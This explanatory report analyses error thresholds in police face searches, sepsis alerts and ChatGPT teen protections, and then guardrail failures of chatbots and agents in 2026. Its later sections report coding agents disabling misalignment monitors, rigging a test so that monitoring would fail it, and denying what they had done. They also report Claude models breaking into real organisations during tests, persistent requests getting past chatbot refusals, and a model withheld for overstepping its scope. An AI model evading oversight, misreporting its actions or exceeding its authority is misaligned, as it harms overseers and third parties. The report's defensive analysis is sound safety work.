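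The table also assumes that reviewers correct every error they see. If they corrected fewer than about 90% of them, the company would do better to skip review. That threshold depends on how much a review costs relative to an error. If an error cost as much as ten reviews, the second model would pay for itself even if reviewers corrected only about 15% of the errors, a slightly higher rate than that of Anthropic's testers. A company can measure its own reviewers' rate much as Anthropic did, by placing a few known errors in the queue.

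Better selection might also keep reviewers alert, because people who often find errors have more reason to keep looking, though Bachar and colleagues didn't measure this. About 71% of the items that the second model passed on were real errors, compared with 35% for the single signal. Live traffic would contain a smaller share of errors than this test, which fixed their number in advance. The results on videos were mixed, with no saving over the best single signal for three of the nine language models. The method also needs labelled examples. Most of the team works at Zefr, the company whose moderation problem they studied.

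Some cases are hard because competent moderators disagree about them, so a single reviewer's verdict depends on who is on duty. *Venire* (2024) uses records of past decisions to predict which cases will divide a team of volunteer moderators and sends those to a panel. Moderators who tried it said they resolved difficult cases more confidently, but that doesn't necessarily mean their decisions were better.

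## What happens when a threshold decides about people?

A reviewer sees only the cases that a threshold selects, and sometimes those cases are people. A person may come under suspicion or miss out on help because of a score, as can happen with police face searches, hospital sepsis warnings and ChatGPT's alerts to parents. In each system, it matters who set the threshold, what data they used, which kind of error they preferred and what the affected person could do about a mistake.

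### Police facial recognition

When British police have a picture of an unknown suspect, perhaps from a security camera, they can compare it with about 19 million police custody photographs. Forces run about 25,000 such searches a month on the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. The software scores how similar each stored photograph is to the suspect's picture and can list those above a threshold as possible matches. A trained operator and then an investigating officer check the list.

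The full results are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used pictures of 401 volunteers and about 180,000 real custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the test database and 3,914 for people who weren't. The last five columns show how often a search for someone who wasn't in the database returned someone else's picture.

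| Threshold | Right person found | Stranger returned, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

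At a threshold of 0.80, a Black woman's picture produced a false match about 100 times as often as a white woman's. That ratio is imprecise because it depends on roughly one false match in about 800 searches for white women. At 0.70, the ratio fell to about five, but the gap between the two false-match rates grew from 10 percentage points to 57. The ratio alone makes 0.70 look fairer, although every group got more false matches at that threshold.

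Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches, but the software then misses people in some groups more often than in others. At that setting, it found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the white people and 87% of the Black people. A false match harms a stranger in the database, who usually belongs to the same group as the person in the picture, while a miss may harm the victim of an unsolved crime or the family of a missing person police are trying to identify.

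The harm to each group also depends on whose pictures the police submit. The laboratory estimated who would come top of the list in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if police searched for each group in proportion to its arrests. White men made up about 69% of the arrests it used but would account for 29% of these false matches, while Black women made up about 1% of the arrests but would account for 9%.

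Wilding and Boffey write in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, a year before the laboratory's report. The National Police Chiefs' Council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The higher threshold also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they got fewer leads, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

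At 25,000 searches a month, the change would reduce the number of searches with a possible match from 14,000 to about 3,500. But counting leads makes a setting that returns more strangers look more useful, because the count includes false leads.

In the laboratory's tests, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the share of people found by only 1.6 points and cut false matches for Black women from 9.9% to 1.2%. Both effects may be larger in police use. The test pictures were mostly good, but police often have worse ones, which can give true matches lower scores, so a higher threshold may lose more of them. The real database is also about 100 times as large, which gives more chances of finding a lookalike, so a higher threshold may prevent more false matches. To compare the two effects, the police would need to know how many of the lost matches were correct, and the published figures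 don't include that.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. However, the Home Office says that the operational setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches if that person is in the database. In the laboratory's test, this was true only for thresholds of about 0.80 or below. The police therefore seem to have accepted more false matches to miss fewer suspects, and to rely on officers to notice the mistakes. The laboratory didn't test how well officers notice them.

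A person whose photograph comes up by mistake can do little about it, because she may never hear of the match. The Home Office requires officers to look for other evidence before they act on a match, but its account doesn't mention notifying the person in the photograph. Even the data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a week before it responded, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). By November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match.

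Better software would make it easier to find suspects without flagging strangers. In December 2025, the Home Office said it had bought another algorithm that could run at settings with no significant differences between groups, and that operational testing would begin early in 2026. Cognitec, which makes the existing software, told Biometric Update that its newer versions had also greatly reduced the bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The police were using version 5.5, while the current version was 5.9.

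A threshold with few false alarms can still be useful to police. In 2024–25, the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist, at a threshold of 0.6. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reports that 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were correct and led to 962 arrests. But a watchlist is much shorter than the national database, and thresholds for different algorithms aren't comparable.

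Police can also decide in advance who may change a threshold and why. Suffolk Police normally keep their live facial recognition threshold at 0.55 or above, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Keep No Record Of Police Use Of Live Facial Recognition*. An authorising officer may lower it if the case justifies it, for example when police are looking for suspects immediately after a terrorist attack. This rule makes one officer responsible for justifying the change, but it doesn't make errors equal between groups.

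### Hospital warnings of sepsis

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic, whose records software many American hospitals use, offers a model that gives each patient a risk score every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold. Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

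The best-known test of that version is *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), which covered 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the hospital used a threshold of 6, chosen from Epic's suggested range. The model raised alerts for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

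The model flagged 6,971 patients. Doctors were already treating many of those who had sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received antibiotics in time, so about one warning in 38 was useful.

A different threshold wouldn't have solved the problem. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, so a higher threshold would have reduced false alarms only by missing even more patients. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not the definition that matters to patients.

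The model also used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. Researchers later tested it on data recorded before patients had received any treatment or medical tests. On that data, it was no more accurate than a coin toss, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

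In 2022, Epic released a second version that uses a different kind of model and lets hospitals adjust it to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, with an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92. The table shows the threshold each health system would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the false alarms that threshold would produce.

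| Health system | Threshold | Patients without sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 17% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 12% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 6% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 4% | 20% |

Michigan would miss many more patients if it copied Emory's threshold, even though both had adjusted the model to their own records. A hospital therefore needs to test the threshold on its own patients. Many hospitals may not have switched to the new model, since more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

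The 60% figure leaves out some of the people who became ill soonest. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they were counted as missed, the model would catch only about 42% of cases at the threshold in the table.

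### The same threshold for young and old

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston. They used a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends for a first evaluation before each health system chooses its own. Staff didn't see the scores during the test.

| Age | Sepsis cases missed | Patients without sepsis flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
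|---|---|---|---|
| Under 34 | 65% | 0.8% | 23% |
| 34 to 69 | 41% | 9% | 16% |
| Over 69 | 33% | 32% | 14% |

The 65% is uncertain because the youngest group had only 54 sepsis cases, but the pattern is expected. Sepsis was ten times as common in the oldest group as in the youngest, so a score that reflects risk will put more older people above any threshold, including many who stay well. In facial recognition, by contrast, much of the difference came from the software being worse at telling some people apart.

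One remedy would be to lower the threshold for younger patients. The model raised only about 60 false alarms among 7,600 young patients without sepsis, so the hospital could probably accept more false alarms to catch some of the missed cases.

Whether a higher false-alarm rate hurts a group depends on how people respond to the alarms. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged 15% of white patients and 6% of Black patients, while it missed a similar share of sepsis cases in both groups. A nurse who responds to a false alarm may take an extra blood sample or just check on the patient, but a police officer who responds to a false match may treat an innocent person as a suspect.

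Hospitals also change how alerts work so that staff don't get too many. Wong and colleagues recommend silencing repeat alerts, perhaps for eight hours after the first one. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated this, the AUC for individual predictions fell from 0.62 to 0.53, close to guessing. They suggest that an early false alarm often silenced a later alert that would have been right. They used the version without local adjustments, so a hospital with an adjusted model might see a smaller drop. It should still check which alerts are silenced, as well as how many.

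In this case the hospital chooses the threshold, usually with advice from Epic, and both errors remain common. A patient whose score stays too low to trigger an alert has no decision to appeal, because nothing visible has happened. She depends on a doctor or nurse noticing her symptoms.

### When does ChatGPT alert a parent?

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for accounts that belong, or seem to belong, to users aged 13 to 17. A parent who links their account to a teenager's can receive a notification in what OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* calls "certain high-risk situations", such as signs of possible self-harm.

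OpenAI decides what triggers a notification, but parents can't find out exactly what the trigger is. When asked which conversations about eating disorders would count, the company said only that any sign of possible "serious self-harm" could lead to an alert, according to Engadget's *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*. OpenAI has also published no safety data for the individual features, so outsiders can't tell what evidence it used to set the trigger.

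Common Sense Media, which rates technology for families, published the most detailed outside test, *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half of them before the launch. To test the alerts, they created more than a dozen new accounts linked to parents and played teenagers in crisis over suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. No parent account received an alert, although the conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour and were explicit from the first few exchanges.

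The testers received four alerts on older accounts. They had sent 990 prompts from one account over several weeks before the launch, and its two alerts came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. They sent 450 prompts from another account after the launch, and its two alerts each came within an hour of testing on the topic. The alerts didn't show when the conversation had happened, and they weren't repeated when the conversations continued.

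Common Sense Media concluded that an alert seems to depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. OpenAI replied that a parent's and a teenager's accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can arrive, and it updated its help page to say so. The testers checked and found that some of their accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and they stood by their interpretation.

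The three-hour delay can explain the lack of alerts on some accounts, but not on those linked for longer. The report doesn't give the number of accounts linked for longer. If 12 accounts were eligible and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations could be as high as about 22%, using a 95% confidence limit. With six eligible accounts, it could be as high as about 39%. Either rate would be far too low for a parent who expects an alert after an explicit conversation about suicide. The evidence that history made the difference is weaker, because the older accounts also differed in how many prompts they had sent.

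The trigger, as tested, errs towards missing crises rather than raising false alarms. One reason to avoid false alarms is that they could reveal something a teenager had a right to keep private, and The Journal reported that OpenAI said it was "limiting what is shared" with parents. Even a correct alert could endanger a teenager like one of the characters in the test, a 14-year-old who lived with an abusive father. But parents who expect an alert in an emergency may take silence to mean that their child is safe.

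Neither parents nor teenagers can change what triggers an alert. Both have to agree to link their accounts, and the teenager can end the link at any time. OpenAI announced eating-disorder alerts in August but didn't start them until 10 September, and it didn't tell parents when they started. A parent who received no alert before then couldn't know whether the feature was working.

A teenager who triggers no alert still depends on what the chatbot says. Child psychiatrists chose 201 prompts that called for a crisis hotline, a health professional or another medical resource. ChatGPT offered at least one of these 77% of the time before the launch and 74% after it, while the share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%. The share that encouraged the user to talk to a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. The two rounds of testing were weeks apart, so a change in the underlying model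 could explain some of the difference.

### When the user's age is uncertain

None of these protections applies if ChatGPT treats a teenager as an adult. OpenAI uses a model to estimate a user's age from signals such as the age they gave, the topics they discuss and the times they are active. The company has committed to applying the under-18 protections when it is uncertain, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*. That implies a low threshold, where even a modest probability that the user is under 18 should be enough to trigger the protections.

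Testers at Common Sense Media registered several ChatGPT accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, discussing puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts switched to the teenage version.

If OpenAI's system was following the stated policy, it must have either classified these users as adults with fairly high confidence or not yet finished assessing them. Adults were posing as the teenagers, and the way they used the accounts may have revealed this. Seven days may also be too short for an assessment. But a user's statement that she is 13 is strong evidence, and it would be odd for a system that leans towards caution to give it so little weight.

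Mistaking an adult for a teenager is also easier to correct than the opposite mistake. An adult whom ChatGPT takes for a teenager can verify her age through an outside identity service, though she gives up some privacy. If ChatGPT takes a 13-year-old for an adult, somebody first has to notice the mistake, and the 13-year-old may have lied about her age to avoid the restrictions.

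## How have guardrails on chatbots and agents failed in use?

In most of the best-documented failures of chatbots and agents in 2026, the check was missing, disabled or based on a false assumption. A better threshold would therefore have done little to prevent them, though it would have helped with many of the errors in police face searches and hospital warnings.

| Case | What went wrong | Who reported it |
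|---|---|---|
| Four chatbots supplied information for planning attacks | Safeguards responded, but investigators got past them | A US government auditor |
| Two OpenAI coding agents disabled monitoring | The agents could change the check | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations | A sealed test environment wasn't sealed | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's weapons filters didn't run on contractors' chats | The check was missing | Anthropic |
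| OpenAI shelved a new model | The model overstepped in internal tests | The press |

Only the first case comes from an outside test. The others are based on what the companies found in their own systems, so they are weak evidence of how common such failures are.

### Refusals that didn't last

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 at the request of Senator Maggie Hassan and published the results on 18 November. The developers didn't know about the test, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

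MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) describes how GAO tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, which it picked using survey and web traffic data. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about mass casualties and the other two to a scenario about economic damage from an attack on the electrical grid. Investigators combined the chatbots' answers with outside sources and their own experience, then consulted experts on whether the resulting plans could work. GAO judged the plans largely viable.

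All four platforms at some point refused requests, removed information or suspended an account. The investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld their prompts and methods and didn't reveal which platform gave which answers.

A covert test can't easily show whether a model's training or a separate filter failed, because both kinds of refusal can look the same to a user. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that one company suspended an account, which is clearly a guardrail, but only after the testing had ended. A suspension that late may prevent further requests, but the user keeps the answers already given. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors couldn't tell whether these removals were safety measures or faults.

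Persistence also makes a good safeguard look much worse. FedScoop reports that GAO discussed more than 300 of its prompts with one company. Suppose a safeguard stops 99% of disguised requests and a user makes 300 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

Locking the account after ten refusals would cut this to about 10%. But a determined user can open another account, and toxicologists might lose access because their harmless questions often trigger filters.

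GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test captured one point in time, had too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between platforms. Even if only 47% of such efforts succeeded, all four would succeed about 5% of the time. One success per platform was still enough to establish that a user could bypass that platform's safeguards.

Anthropic also questioned whether the chatbots had offered any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. OpenAI objected that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from those of the investigators and their other sources. These are good objections to any claim about how much the chatbots would help an attacker, but they don't explain why the safeguards blocked requests at first and later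 let the information through.

The companies also said their systems had improved. Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models, and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said it had strengthened its safeguards since. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company verified this. Replaying old requests is also a fairly easy test, because a real investigator who was refused would try something else.

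Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* describes how Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. Publishing the methods would help attackers, but GAO could share them privately with the companies. Without the methods, a company can't be sure it has fixed the weakness the investigators found.

### Monitors that agents could change

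On 20 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its coding agents had disabled or weakened misalignment monitoring, which looks for signs that an AI system is acting against people's wishes. Both agents were doing ordinary engineering work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) gives a detailed account.

In the first case, a researcher asked an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol to build evaluation tasks from employee feedback on Slack, a workplace chat app, and told it not to post there. When the monitor on this work stalled, the agent decided that the ban on messages didn't cover automatic safety alerts. A second agent working under it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then reversed itself and had the alerts suppressed. The monitor kept recording its findings, but nobody received them, and the agent told the researcher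 only that it had sent no messages.

Claude Code's auto mode often fails by reading a permission too broadly, whereas Sol's agent read a prohibition too broadly. This removed a safeguard that the researcher had never mentioned, though it can look like caution because the agent was apparently doing less than it might have.

The second case happened three days later, on 6 October, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). A user asked an agent running on GPT-6 Astra to copy part of a program from a reference version without changing the existing tools. Another agent had told it never to disable the monitor. When Astra handed the job to a second agent, it softened the instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took the new wording as permission to drop the monitor. They also replaced an automatic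 test that required monitoring with one that failed if monitoring was present. When the user asked Astra whether it had removed the monitor, it said it hadn't.

Astra's case is another reason to check delegated tasks, as auto mode does, because a firm prohibition had become a matter of judgement during delegation. It also suggests that asking an agent is a poor way to find out whether its monitoring is on.

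The Korea Times describes the monitor as Astra's own, but in Help Net Security's account it seems to have belonged to the program the agent was migrating. OpenAI had seen several other cases in which an agent started a new deployment with monitoring off. In those cases, the agent was still monitored, but whatever it had launched was not. TechRadar's *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails* reports that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the models involved because they were less capable. That is hard to reconcile with the other account, and the exemption TechRadar describes covered models equivalent to GPT-6 Luna, not Sol or Astra.

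*Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that OpenAI listed no outside parties as affected. But no automatic control stopped either run, and neither incident received the top severity rating, the only one that alerts the security team immediately.

OpenAI already required Auto-review, its reviewing agent, for all internal use of Codex, and expected it to block attempts to get around security measures. OpenAI has now given the reviewer specific instructions about misalignment monitoring. This may not be enough if an agent removes a monitor by editing a file in its workspace, because Codex's default settings don't send those edits to the reviewer. OpenAI's internal settings may be stricter.

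The company also plans to require a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the monitoring is adequate, for every category of work its agents launch. It would automatically terminate any work without a valid safety case. This looks like the stronger change because an agent couldn't escape it by reinterpreting its instructions.

OpenAI says it has no satisfying explanation for what the agents did. They may have been too persistent in finishing their tasks, or they may tend to evade monitoring in particular. To find out which, the company plans paired evaluations, repeated runs from the same point and studies of the models' internal activations. Clearer instructions might fix most of the problem if agents remove any component that gets in their way, but agents that single out monitors might find a way around each new instruction. Two incidents can't settle the question, partly because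 a company that looks for disabled monitors will find those before it finds other missing components. In either case, OpenAI could keep the monitor where an agent has no permission to change it.

### "No internet access"

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) begins with OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests and found six in which Claude had reached the internet and broken into the systems of real organisations. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four of the runs.

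The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access. But the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the environment.

Anthropic had also left off the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public products, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. That is reasonable in a sealed environment, but the safety of the whole exercise then depended solely on the environment being sealed, which nobody had properly checked. Anthropic says its usual safeguards would have blocked the attacks.

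The three models responded differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real, and in none of them did it stop for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public registry of Python code. It had noted that this would be a real attack if the internet was real, then convinced itself otherwise, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026. The software ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, until PyPI's own security systems removed it.
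- An unreleased research model broke into one company's application, later worked out that the target had nothing to do with the exercise, and stopped.

Anthropic cautiously suggests that newer models may behave better, but three models in three different exercises are far too few to establish a trend.

The false statement about the internet explains part of this behaviour, because it made every system that Claude could reach look like part of the exercise. The prompt also set no limits on where to search. Anthropic thinks a clear list of permitted targets would probably have kept Claude off the internet. Qu and colleagues found that Claude Code took no overeager actions when its prompt stated what the user had authorised, which supports this view. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that the system was real, so a mistake about the environment can't be the whole explanation.

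In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to act as people intend. But in a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits before release hadn't warned it that "misalignment of this severity was present", and described new tests, including a misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test whose designers had deliberately given it access.

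The earliest intrusion took place in April, and Anthropic found it in July. The office of US Rep. Casar complained in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The complaint seems fair, since Anthropic began looking two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The two affected organisations it had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

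Reading a sample of transcripts would probably not have helped. With six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including one. An alarm on outgoing connections would have covered every run without having to interpret what Claude was trying to do. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring and a check of all internet routes among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. It has since resumed testing with changes to containment, monitoring and the rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

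### The filter that wasn't running

Anthropic's filters for biological weapons questions, however accurate, can't protect against misuse in traffic that doesn't pass through them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on a risk report the company published in August 2026. The filters were off for these chats for eleven months, from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026.

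If a share u of harmful messages never reaches a filter, and the filter misses a share m of those it reads, the overall miss rate is

u + (1 − u) × m.

If a filter misses 5% of the harmful messages it checks, and a tenth of all harmful messages never reach it, 14.5% get through overall. A test of the classifier alone would still show a 5% miss rate. The danger here was probably lower because contractors are a smaller and better-known group than the public. But 133 million chats went unfiltered by accident, and comparing the daily number of chats with the number of filter verdicts would have exposed the gap almost immediately.

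### A release that OpenAI called off

In late September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems*, also second-hand, gives a different reason, that the model reportedly showed more deception than its predecessors. Both could be true, since an agent that exceeds its scope may also deceive people to conceal it.

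Guardrails, in the sense used here, apply to particular actions, so a decision about whether to release a whole model isn't one. Such a decision can still deal with a fault that no confidence threshold would correct. OpenAI could have released the model with tighter controls, but those controls would have had to catch every overstep that training had failed to prevent.

Shelving a model protects only the people who would have used it. The October monitoring failures happened in OpenAI's own coding work, with models that the public could already use. Nobody has published a test of all three models on the same jobs to check Engadget's suggestion that the shelved model must be much more deceitful.

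### Failing open and failing closed

A check "fails open" if the action goes ahead when the check breaks, and "fails closed" if the action stops. The Shanghai hospital's prescription check failed open when a pharmacist ran out of time. OpenAI recommends failing closed for cybersecurity work.

If its fraud check crashes, the shop can choose between failing open and failing closed with the same cost comparison that sets a threshold. If 9% of claims are fraudulent and each claim is for 40 dollars, paying claims unchecked loses an average of 3.60 dollars per claim. If holding a claim until the check works again costs 1 dollar in annoyed customers, the shop should fail closed. At 1% fraud, paying unchecked loses only 0.40 dollars per claim, so the shop should fail open and pay Dana.

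This calculation assumes that the check breaks at random. If a fraud ring can crash it, most of the claims made during a crash may be fraudulent, and failing open rewards the attack. An agent that can disable its own monitor raises a similar problem, because the unmonitored jobs are no longer a random sample.

In Anthropic's tests, a network that failed closed would have refused every outside connection unless somebody had approved it. Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck recommends this in SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing*, arguing that "a model's own judgement is not a containment control". The testers would still have to verify the setting, because they had believed the network was closed. They could try to reach an outside address before each run and cancel the run if they connected.

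The contractors' chats failed open, which is dangerous partly because everything appears to work. A system that failed closed would have withheld each reply until a filter verdict arrived, and many complaints would have revealed the fault on the first day.

Failing closed, which means stopping when a safeguard gives no verdict, would have done little in GAO's test. The refusals show that the safeguards were running, but at some point they allowed a request they should have stopped, and failing closed doesn't catch wrong verdicts. A company can only reduce such errors by making its safeguards' judgements more accurate or by setting stricter rules for what happens after the first refusal.

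In the monitoring cases, a job that fails closed would stop when its monitor stops sending alerts. OpenAI's plan to terminate work without a valid safety case follows this principle. But stopping the job gives an agent trying to finish it a reason to tamper with the monitor, and in the first case the trouble started when the monitor stalled. The control that stops the job therefore has to be somewhere the agent can't edit it. Astra's replacement test was also a check, and if OpenAI's software had refused to run any program that failed it, only versions without a monitor would have run.
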